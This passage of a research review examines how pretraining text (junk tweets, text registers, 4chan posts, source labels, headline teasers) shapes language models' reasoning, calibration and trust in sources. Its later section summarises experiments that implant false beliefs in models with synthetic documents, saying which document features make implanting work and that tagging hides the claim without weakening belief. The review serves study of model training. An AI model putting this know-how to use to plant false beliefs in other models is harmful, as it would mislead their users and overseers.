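| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | −6.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.9 | −0.7 |

For two of the four models, the M2 change is small enough to be due to chance. Xing and colleagues summarise their results with Hedges' g, which divides the average difference between junk and control by the spread among models. It exceeds 0.3 for reasoning and long-text skills under both definitions of junk. This effect is small but not trivial, though it is based on only four models.

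### Ordinary web text as a comparison

Continued pretraining on any text can damage a model, so Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the same amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, and on randomly chosen tweets. RULER, the other test in the table, measures how well a model finds and combines information in a long text.

| Text for continued pretraining | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER |
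|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 93.9% |
| M2 control | 76.6% | 93.8% |
| M2 junk | 67.7% | 86.2% |
| C4 | 66.6% | 90.3% |
| Random tweets | 66.8% | 76.4% |
| M1 control | 72.1% | 89.7% |
| M1 junk | 57.2% | 71.0% |

On the reasoning test, M2 junk did no more damage than C4. On RULER, it did somewhat more damage than C4 but much less than random tweets. If clickbait and unsupported assertions were the harmful part of Twitter, a set of them should have done more damage than a random sample. The M2 labels seem to identify harmless tweets better than harmful ones.

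M1 junk gives clearly worse results than C4 on both tests, which missing evidence explains poorly. The reasoning score fell by 16.6 points from control to junk when the researchers selected tweets by popularity alone, and by 10.0 points when they selected by length alone. Popularity has no obvious connection with evidence, since a popular tweet may be a joke or a football result. The M1 junk was angrier and more negative than its control, and used "I" and "me" more often. Its vocabulary was about as varied as the control's and it had fewer duplicates, so neither poor vocabulary nor repetition explains the result.

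With a learning rate ten times lower, which makes each training step change the model less, the gap between M1 junk and control on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also lost about five points on ARC-Challenge after training on M1 junk, when tested without written reasoning. That loss was measured against the model before this training, so some of it may come from continued pretraining itself.

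The study also reports that junk raises scores on a personality test for traits such as psychopathy. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on M1 junk, and from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on only the M1 control tweets, which were long and had no engagement. The rise with the control tweets was therefore about half as large.

The group submitted an earlier version, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, to the ICLR 2026 conference. That version aimed to "causally isolate data quality", but the revised abstract drops the phrase, and the new title calls the work a pilot study on Twitter/X. The group itself ran the comparisons with C4, random tweets and the larger model, so they are not independent replications.

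### Answers that skip the reasoning

When models trained on junk got an answer wrong, they had often given no reasoning at all, even though the prompt asked them to think step by step. This is the finding closest to the worry about claim-only text. Xing and colleagues use the term "thought skipping" for this failure and two related ones, reasoning without a plan and leaving out planned steps.

The researchers compared the full M1 junk model with one trained on tweets chosen only for being short, because short training texts might lead to short answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the wrong answers by type.

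| | Short tweets only | M1 junk (short and popular) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of 1,172 | 402 | 501 |
| No reasoning | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| Reasoning without a plan | 35.9% | 10.6% |
| Factual error | 33.3% | 11.8% |

The number of wrong answers without reasoning rose from about 120 to about 375, so shortness alone can't explain the increase. The model appears to have learned to give conclusions and leave out the support.

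But the comparison used M1 junk, which the researchers chose without looking at what the tweets said. The labels are also rough. GPT-4o-mini found no reasoning in 84% of the M1 junk model's wrong answers in the main comparison, but in 74.8% in this one. The control model's figure in the main comparison was also over 70%, so junk strengthened an existing tendency. The test also doesn't show whether a model that skips its working on a science question would leave out evidence when it writes about the news.

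Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the M1 junk model. When it criticised and revised its own answers, it skipped fewer steps but made more errors overall. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical mistakes, so some of the improvement came from outside the model.

Retraining restored more than half of the lost skill with long texts but very little of the lost reasoning. The researchers increased the instruction training to 50,000 examples, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried training on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, which helped less. In the best retrained models, the gap with the original model shrank from 22.9 points to 9 on RULER, which tests skill with long texts, and from 20.0 to 17.3 on the reasoning test.

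C4 was an odd choice for restoring reasoning, because training on it lowered an undamaged model's score by more than ten points. The study also doesn't show whether commercial post-training, which is much more extensive than 50,000 examples, would remove the habit.

### One kind of text at a time

The tweet experiments altered models that were already trained. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, each on a single *register*, a type of text defined by its situation and purpose. They used a classifier to sort a large English web corpus into registers such as news, opinion and how-to guides, then trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on each for about 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks for most of the models.

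| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that are both how-to and informational | 46.5% |
| Whole corpus, unsorted | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to guides and recipes | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs together) | 44.1% |
| Informational pages, such as wikis | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
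| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on opinion text beat the models trained on wikis and on news, which suggests that assertive text is not harmful in itself. Adding opinion text to a mixture of how-to guides, descriptions and the combined how-to and informational pages also raised the average from 46.6% to 47.5%. This was the best result in the study, and higher than the 46.6% for a model trained on FineWeb. Adding narrative text to that mixture lowered the average slightly, to 47.2%.

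Opinion writing often gives reasons, so this result doesn't show that missing evidence is harmless. A reviewer who calls a hotel dreadful usually mentions the noise or the damp. The opinion register also includes sermons and opinion blogs, which may argue at length from premises they never support. Nobody checked how many of the opinion pages gave reasons or how many of the news pages gave evidence, so the ranking could arise because models learn from the arguments in opinion pieces or because they learn from the everyday situations described there. The second explanation has some support, since the model trained on opinion writing did best on tests of common sense and social situations.

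The model trained on advertising did badly on every benchmark and scored below random guessing on ARC-Challenge. This may only mean that models learn little from advertisements, not that they learn bad habits. After 2 billion tokens the advertising and opinion models were almost level, at 33.6% and 34.3%. By the end the opinion model had gained 10.3 points and the advertising model 5.7, so training on advertising still improved the model, but more slowly. Showing that advertising does harm would require adding it to a good mixture without reducing the rest, and none of the study's mixtures included advertisements.

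News articles did relatively well on MMLU, the broad exam, perhaps because they cover politics, business and science, but they did poorly on most of the other tests. This is surprising, since news usually names its sources. Myntti and colleagues note that the low ranking of news contrasts with earlier work on Norwegian copyrighted text. They trained only one model per dataset, so small differences, such as the one between opinion and how-to guides, are weak evidence.

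### Searching for the best mixture

Wettig and colleagues varied many kinds of text at once by training 512 tiny models, with 50 million parameters each, on random mixtures of their 24 formats. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers on two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, the second of which is a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the results from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted result.

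| Format | Share of corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Truncated | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| News Article | 9.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| User Review | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
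| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |

Both the search and the register experiments indicate that models need less commercial text and less news. Their results differ on reviews, which Myntti and colleagues count as opinion and which the search gives no weight for MMLU. For HellaSwag, the search keeps more than half of the spam but little of the truncated text, perhaps because models can't learn how a passage should continue from a page that breaks off.

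The unchanged share for truncated pages under MMLU is weak evidence that they are harmless. The search penalised mixtures that differed greatly from the corpus, so a format that made no measurable difference would tend to keep its natural share. The listicle result looks like noise, because the mixture for each benchmark alone contains fewer listicles than the corpus, yet the mixture for both contains more. The fitted model ranked 50 held-out mixtures quite accurately (a rank correlation of 0.86 for MMLU and 0.94 for HellaSwag), but that doesn't make the weight of every small format reliable.

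Wettig and colleagues then trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on the mixture for both benchmarks. It averaged 53.4% on nine tests, compared with 51.6% for a model trained on the original mixture. They can't attribute the improvement to removing spam, because the combined share of tutorials and academic writing also rose from 6.3% to 37.2% of the text.

### What the scores don't measure

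None of these studies measured calibration or whether a model cites sources. A benchmark score doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't record how confident the model was in its answers. Wettig and colleagues used the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, but they didn't compare confidence with accuracy.

Measuring calibration would have taken little extra work. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often count the option that a small model gives the highest probability as its answer, and they can calculate expected calibration error from the same probabilities. Citing is harder to measure this way because the model writes no text. The models trained on junk tweets did write out their reasoning, so someone could check those transcripts for hedges and flat assertions.

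The choice of training text is a bigger obstacle. M2 junk had more hashtags, exclamation marks, clickbait words and toxic language than its control, which included long political commentary. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of a particular type of content, such as misinformation. A better comparison would take only the tweets that GPT-4o-mini marked down for unsupported assertions and pair each one with a sourced tweet of similar length on the same subject. Register studies could make a similar comparison between opinion pages that argue for their conclusions and those that don't.

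### Whether some bad data helps

The experiments so far treat a lower score after training as a reason to remove the text, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give a reason to hesitate. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4. Keeping the amount of C4 the same, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up as much as 25% of the text.

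As expected, the models trained on more 4chan data were mostly more toxic at first, but several common methods then made them less toxic than a model trained only on C4. One method, *steering*, shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept as it generates text. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of benign and hostile statements about minority groups.

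| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the C4 model with strong steering, and better at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering made its predictions much worse. Steering worked best when 4chan made up ten per cent of the training data, and toxicity rose again above that share.

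Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for a concept i, whose direction is vᵢ, as its largest similarity to any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

A value of 0 means the concept has its own direction, and 1 means it shares a line with another concept. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as it appeared more often in the training data. If toxicity works the same way, it can be removed from a model trained on plenty of toxic text without much damage to unrelated abilities. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text somewhat better after the model was trained on 4chan.

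By analogy, a model trained on some claim-only text might learn what an unsupported claim looks like, and post-training could then teach it to avoid making such claims. Li and colleagues studied only toxicity and left other traits to future work. The analogy may also fail because a model can usually recognise abuse from the words on the page, but a bare claim is often worded just like a well-supported one. A model can learn a clear internal direction for unsupported text only if something in the training text marks it as unsupported.

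## Whether models give less weight to unreliable or unsupported text

A careful reader treats a claim as provisional until they see the evidence. Language models can learn similar caution about a source that other training text contradicts, but experiments so far haven't shown them learning it about a source that only leaves out its evidence. Training treats all pages alike, so a model can learn this caution only from patterns in the text.

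### Learning which label to trust

The clearest evidence that a model can discount a source comes from an experiment with made-up labels. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the open 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia in two stages on facts about 4,000 famous people.

In the first stage, the researchers replaced people's names with aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training examples included definitions that linked an alias to a name, and questions and answers that used only the alias, such as what xyz did ("Queen"). Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the questions and answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. An unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates,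 while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK.

In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. The definitions were all correct, whichever tag they had, and the training text included no questions about the new aliases. When the researchers then asked the model about these aliases, it answered better if the definition had the reliable tag. The training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both equally well but made more use of the reliably tagged ones when answering questions.

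The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. It also appeared in other models, including Llama 2 7B, and was stronger in larger ones. Its size depended on how well the tags predicted accuracy. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the model ignored the tags. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. Models could absorb the occasional errors of a publisher with a good record in the same way.

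When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account of trust, and the researchers can't explain it. When they merged the two stages, however, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

Part of the mechanism may lie in the *gradient*, the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters. If a definition has gradient d and a question about the same alias has gradient q, the researchers measure how well the two line up with their cosine similarity:

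similarity = (d · q) / (|d| × |q|)

A small training step on the definition also improves the answer to the question when the similarity is positive, and makes almost no difference when it is zero. Similarity was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on any of them. The researchers don't know why.

The model also doesn't seem to store where it learned something. When it answered a question about an alias, a simple classifier that read its internal activity could not identify which tag the definition had carried, at least when the tag came first in the definition. If the same is true of web text, a finished chatbot may be unable to identify what it learned from poor sources.

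This toy experiment differs from the case of teasers in that neither source gave any evidence. The model came to favour one tag because other training examples agreed with its definitions. A teaser from a careful newspaper will usually agree with other reports of the same event, so this kind of learning should make a model trust the teaser, however little evidence it contains.

Judging sources by agreement can also go wrong. In the earlier supplement example, ninety teasers agree and ten trial reports contradict them, so a model might learn to discount the reports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could appear consistent enough to mislead a model about which sources are reliable.

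### Grouping truthful and untruthful authors

Most web pages have no reliability tag, but a model might still infer what kind of author wrote them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that authors who tend to be right share features, such as a formal style, and that authors who tend to be wrong share others. A model could learn these two groups, which the researchers call *personas*, and use them to predict how a text will continue.

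They tested the idea by training a small model from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each line named an author, an operation, two numbers and a result. Every operation had a true meaning and a false one. For instance, if an operation truly meant addition, a truthful author would usually get 5 from 3 and 2, while an untruthful author might subtract and get 1. Truthful authors used the true meaning 80% to 100% of the time, and untruthful ones 0% to 20%.

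In one version, two authors were truthful on all four operations and a third was untruthful on all four. Four other authors appeared in the training text for only three of the operations. When the researchers tested the model on the fourth operation for these authors, it gave mostly true results for the one who had been truthful on the other three and mostly false results for the one who had been untruthful on them.

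In the other version, the first three authors were each truthful on only two operations, with little overlap. The model gave false results for the most truthful of the other four authors, because it followed the author with the most similar record, who was wrong on the fourth operation. The model could therefore carry truthfulness over to a new subject only when some authors were consistently truthful across subjects.

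Joshi and colleagues also looked for personas in Alpaca, an early chatbot based on Llama. They fine-tuned it on true or false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions, and tested it on different questions, including a second set of misconceptions from BIG-bench. The table shows the percentage of answers that human judges rated truthful.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA | BIG-bench misconceptions |
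|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA questions | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers to TruthfulQA questions | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The training questions were factually unrelated to the test questions, so the model can't have improved by learning the answers. Training on correct trivia answers did not help. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning switched the model to a truthful persona it already had.

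Part of the gain may come from the model learning to say "no" more, which is often correct on TruthfulQA because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On the second set of questions, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Training on false answers lowered it by 23.5 points.

A model that groups authors can still learn what the untruthful ones say. In the arithmetic experiment, simple classifiers could recover both the true and the false result from the model's internal activity with 79% to 100% accuracy, whichever author the line named, compared with below 50% for an unrelated operation. The model apparently computed both results and then output the one that matched the author. By analogy, a chatbot that has learned a false health claim might give the correct answer to a carefully worded question and the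 false one to a question that resembles a clickbait headline.

A model that groups text by author would probably put a teaser with the full articles from the same newspaper, since the same journalists write both in the same style. It would then treat the teaser's claim like the newspaper's other claims, whether or not the teaser included the evidence. An SEO page is more likely to end up in an untruthful group, but because of its authorship and style rather than its lack of evidence, so a well-sourced page in the same style could end up there too.

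### Junk text and the knowledge a model stores

A model with limited memory might at least avoid spending it on poor text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model stores by training it on invented biographies, each giving facts such as a person's birth date, university and employer. Because the researchers generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information the model must have learned to recall them as accurately as it did. Dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity ratio:

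capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored / number of parameters

The ratio reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. The researchers then filled seven-eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies of 100 million other invented people. Each of these people appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them.

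The junk greatly reduced what the model learned from the useful biographies. Putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography reversed much of the loss. The table compares each result with the result for 100 presentations and no junk.

| Presentations of each useful fact | Junk, no special token | Junk, special token on useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times less | 2 times less |
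| 300 | 3 times less | No loss |
| 600 | 1.5 times less | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less | Not reported |

In the first row, a model with 100 million parameters would store as little as 5 million bits of useful knowledge instead of about 100 million, or about 50 million with the token. The researchers didn't tell the model what the token meant. It learned to prioritize text that began with the token because that text contained facts worth remembering. The researchers suggest that starting each page with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org, would have a similar effect.

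"Junk" in this experiment means rare text, rather than false or unsupported text. The useful biographies also gave no evidence for their facts. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm. A false claim on thousands of teasers is closer to this repetitive junk, which takes up little memory because the model only needs to learn it once. One-off details on product pages, such as serial numbers, are closer to the harmful kind. The experiment is therefore evidence that labels help a model prioritize which facts to memorize, but it doesn't show that they help it distinguish true claims from false ones.

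### Putting the web address before each page

Developers could easily label each page with its real source, because Common Crawl stores every page's address, but standard pretraining leaves the address out. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. They did not train the model to predict the domain.

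A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so including the addresses cut the data needed by a third. The researchers ran each version only once.

Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit didn't depend on the meaning of names like "wikipedia". The researchers conclude that the address helps mainly by grouping pages from the same source. The model could still have learned which sources to trust, because the reliability tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues were also random strings, and their model learned from experience which one to rely on. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may organise the text better without learning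 anything about quality.

The model did learn to associate web addresses with some answers. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan. Most of the difference between the two sites comes from the trivia address raising the score, perhaps because trivia sites are full of questions with correct answers. The 4chan address lowered the score by only about a point, which is little evidence that the model gives worse answers when a prompt points to a poor source.

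Later studies tested which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and found a benefit only from full web addresses. Labels for quality, topic and format did not speed up training. The study also couldn't reproduce the gain from the method used by Gao and colleagues, possibly because it used different data and tests. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tried more detailed labels in the same set-up. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

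| Label before each page | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, rounded to a whole number | 46.6% |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, from fixed lists of 24 each | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3% |

More precise topic labels helped as much as more precise quality scores, even though a topic label doesn't measure quality. The gain from the quality scores therefore may not mean that the model learned to pay more attention to better pages. The corpus was also poorly suited to testing whether models give less weight to worse pages, because FineWeb-Edu had already excluded every page that scored below 3 out of 5.

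The fixed list of formats, which came from Wettig and colleagues, includes "Truncated", so these models trained on some cut-off pages that had a label in front identifying them as cut off. Training with the labels made no difference to average accuracy, but the corpus contains few cut-off pages, and the benchmarks don't test whether a model treats those pages' claims as true. The models did learn something from the labels, since average accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.5% when the researchers supplied a suitable topic and format at test time.

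What a model learns from source labels may not help much when a user asks a short question without naming a source. In the first of these two studies, addresses raised the average by 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but only 0.2 points when it included none. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, among models trained on artificial languages, those trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt and caught up only when the prompt was longer. A model that relies on labels in training may get less practice at inferring the source from the text.

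### Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

The main evidence against the idea that models discount unreliable text comes from experiments in which Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to implant false beliefs. For each of 24 claims, ranging from plausible to absurd, they usually mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The model's belief in most of the claims persisted when the researchers warned it that it had just trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, allowing longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the beliefs. If these results carry over to ordinary training, reasoning won't necessarily weaken a belief that a model absorbed from teasers.

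The documents didn't have to be convincing. The researchers started with poor ones that were vague, contradicted the background story in places and contained unfilled blanks such as "[Name Here]", then improved one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent and having them state the claim more directly helped a great deal, while making them more realistic helped little. Headlines and teasers already state their claims directly, so they have one of the two features that mattered most.

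With the total number of documents held constant, a model trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions about the claim almost as well as one trained on many kinds of document, but it was much worse at applying the claim to related problems. Ninety teasers rewritten from one press release resemble the paraphrases more than the varied documents, so a model might learn from them to repeat that a supplement works without drawing many further conclusions from it.

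Models did resist some claims because of their content. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, took more documents to implant, and models often abandoned them when challenged. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted well how firmly the model would adopt it (r² was nearly 0.6 on most tests, where 1 is perfect prediction). The claim that a little-known supplement works contradicts little else in the training text, so a model would probably not resist it much.

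Sometimes the model's internal activity still differed between false and true claims. In a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted, a classifier trained on that activity could pick out most of the false ones. It missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended, which are common in news. The classifier may also have relied on the synthetic documents using more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

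The effects of a false claim seem fairly local. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that control beliefs in Llama 3 8B remained largely stable compared with other categories.

These experiments expose models to each claim more often than is typical. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and few teasers have that many copies. The large number of documents may also explain the earlier finding that a source's apparent credibility made almost no difference. Belief in the more plausible claims was already strong by 10,000 documents, so at 40,000 the test might not detect that weak sources were given slightly less weight. Repeating the credibility test with a few hundred or a few thousand documents would be more informative.

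Slocum and colleagues found that their models tended to bring up the implanted false claim in unrelated conversations, so they began each synthetic document with the same tag. The models then mentioned the claim much less often but believed it about as strongly. Unlike the unreliable tag in the earlier experiment, this tag had not previously been attached to false statements. The result suggests that a model can learn to associate a claim with a particular kind of document and still treat the claim as true.

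### Claims that come with arguments, doubts or denials

None of these studies compares documents that argue for a claim with documents that only assert it. The closest is Slocum and colleagues' finding that documents in realistic forms, such as news articles and academic papers, implanted beliefs better than the same amount of plain explanatory text. But the realistic documents didn't necessarily give more reasons for their claims than the plain text did, so the comparison is more about form than evidence.

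Krasheninnikov and colleagues provide a little evidence on denials. In one version of their experiment, definitions used "is" and "is not" in place of random tags. For example, a model might train on statements that one alias is Darwin and another is not Curie. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model had absorbed the "is" statements better. But "is" had no advantage when they asked about the person's attributes, such as the country where the person had lived. The model seems to have linked the second alias with Curie's life despite training on a statement that the alias was not Curie.

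The researchers give no figures for this test, and they used only one fairly small model. But if an outright denial has so little effect on how a model answers related questions, milder signals of doubt may also have little effect. A model trained on a headline that working from home "may" harm your health could come to associate working from home with poor health almost as strongly as if the headline had left out the "may".

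Fact-checking sites might have more influence because they give verdicts on many claims. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model could infer from a few of these verdicts which other statements belong with the true ones, but they didn't test this.

### What could give a teaser away

A model could recognise a teaser from its address, its style or its subscription notice, but each is a weak guide to whether the claim is true. Most training text doesn't include the address, and a newspaper's teasers have the same domain as its complete articles. The address would be more useful for a site that reposts only headlines and opening lines, since nearly every page there would be a teaser. A newspaper's teasers are also written in the same style as its complete articles.

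A subscription notice is more specific, but it comes after the claim, and filters often delete it. In the experiment with reliability tags, putting the tag at the end of the definition removed the model's preference for the reliable source on direct questions and weakened it on the others. A notice at the bottom of a teaser may have the same problem. A developer could avoid it by putting a "Truncated" label at the top of the page, as the experiments with format labels did.

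None of these studies tested whether a model gives a claim less weight when it recognises the text as a teaser, and there is a reason to expect that it wouldn't. A model learns to discount a label when claims under that label conflict with other text. If a newspaper's teasers are as accurate as its complete articles, discounting them wouldn't improve the model's predictions. Readers are cautious about teasers partly because they can't tell whether the study was large enough or the finding as broad as the headline suggests, and agreement between pages doesn't settle either question.

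A small change to the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues would test whether evidence matters in its own right. Definitions with either tag would be equally accurate, but only those with one of the tags would include a reason. In the second stage, the researchers would remove the reasons from all the definitions. If the model still learned more from definitions with the tag that used to come with reasons, it would have learned to give more weight to supported text, separately from accuracy.

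## Where a model's confident wording comes from

An assistant can sound certain without using any word for certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of naming the capital of Mauritania. The table adds a numerical confidence level, which models usually give only when asked.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain assertion | "It's Nouakchott." |
| Strengthener | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." |
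| Weakener | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." |
| Number on request | "It's Nouakchott", followed by "0.9" when the user asks how likely that is to be right |

In linguistics, *epistemic markers* are words and phrases that signal certainty (strengtheners) or doubt (weakeners, or hedges). People read a plain assertion as confident even though it has no marker. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain assertions nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones. When the opening contained a weakener, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

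Models also write plain assertions by default. With an ordinary multiple-choice prompt, nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023 included a marker of how certain they were in only 5% of their answers. Claim-only text is often worded the same way. The four-day-week teaser, for example, makes its claims without using "certainly" or "undoubtedly". A model could therefore learn to sound confident from such pages even if they contained no confident phrases, and counting those phrases would not reveal this.

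### What "I'm sure" means on the web

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tested what models had learned about markers by putting them in the prompt. They added one of 50 phrases after a trivia question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and had GPT-3 complete the answer. Average accuracy across four sets of questions was 40% with phrases expressing certainty (strengtheners) and 47% with phrases expressing doubt (weakeners), the opposite of what we would expect if the model had learned that confident speakers tend to be right.

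On one set of questions, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Most of the drop in accuracy came from verbs that presuppose that the answer is true, as in "We realize it's". Phrases that cited a source often raised accuracy. On the same set, "Online says it's" led to 66% correct answers, compared with 63% for the question alone, even though the attribution was made up. The difference between certain and hedged wording was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 79.3% after phrases like "I am certain" and 82.2% after hedges.

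The researchers then looked for an explanation in the Pile, an open training corpus. They counted phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty in its text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums.

| Phrases | Per million words of questions | Per million words of answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People who ask for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those who reply often suggest a solution politely and tentatively. A model that copies these patterns may associate "I'm sure" with a person who doesn't know the answer. "100%" can also mislead. Of 100 examples of its use that researchers read, 44 included a negation, half of those expressed doubt (as in "I'm not 100% sure"), and only three expressed complete certainty.

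These counts fit the experiment but don't prove the explanation, because they come from one group of forums and the researchers did not retrain a model on text with the phrases rearranged. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn where a confident phrase tends to appear without learning that it should go with a correct answer.

### Hedging in news, science and marketing

The available counts don't show that news hedges less than science. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) tested this idea on writing about genetically modified organisms. Annotators marked 28% of 78 news sentences as uncertain, compared with 20% of 75 sentences from scientific publications, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate dataset, 23% of Wikipedia sentences and 17% of sentences from biology papers were uncertain, a statistically significant difference.

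Promotional writing uses more strengtheners than academic writing. *Between detachment and commitment* compares 30 academic articles with the press releases that promoted them. Strengtheners were common in the releases, but the releases also contained hedges that acknowledged scientific uncertainty, which made them more credible. No comparable count seems to exist for SEO or product pages, the formats of most interest here.

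The style of scientific writing is also changing. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compares abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Hedging declined in AI, statistics and quantitative biology but increased in medicine, where expressions of certainty also became more common. The study found no general shift towards assertiveness. A stated limitation is that it counted words without checking how they were used.

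Even from a precise count of hedges, we would learn little about the evidence on a page. The StudyFinds headline that working from home "may" be much worse for your health contains a hedge but no evidence. An academic paper can report a measurement without a hedge because the data are in the table below.

Models appear to pick up differences between registers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares answers written for a neutral setting, a news article, a school and Reddit. Models hedged most in the neutral setting, which reflects their default style. Hedging words there reached 1.81% of the text on one topic, life expectancy. This is some evidence that models associate news, school and Reddit writing with fewer hedges, but it also suggests that their default style is not a simple copy of news.

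*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* compares the most frequent markers of confidence or doubt in several corpora with the most frequent ones in the answers of six commercial models. The two rankings were moderately similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.33 to 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The correlation was weaker for confidence expressed as a number. The researchers don't know whether the models trained on those corpora. Some similarity was likely anyway, because a word like "might" is common in almost any English text.

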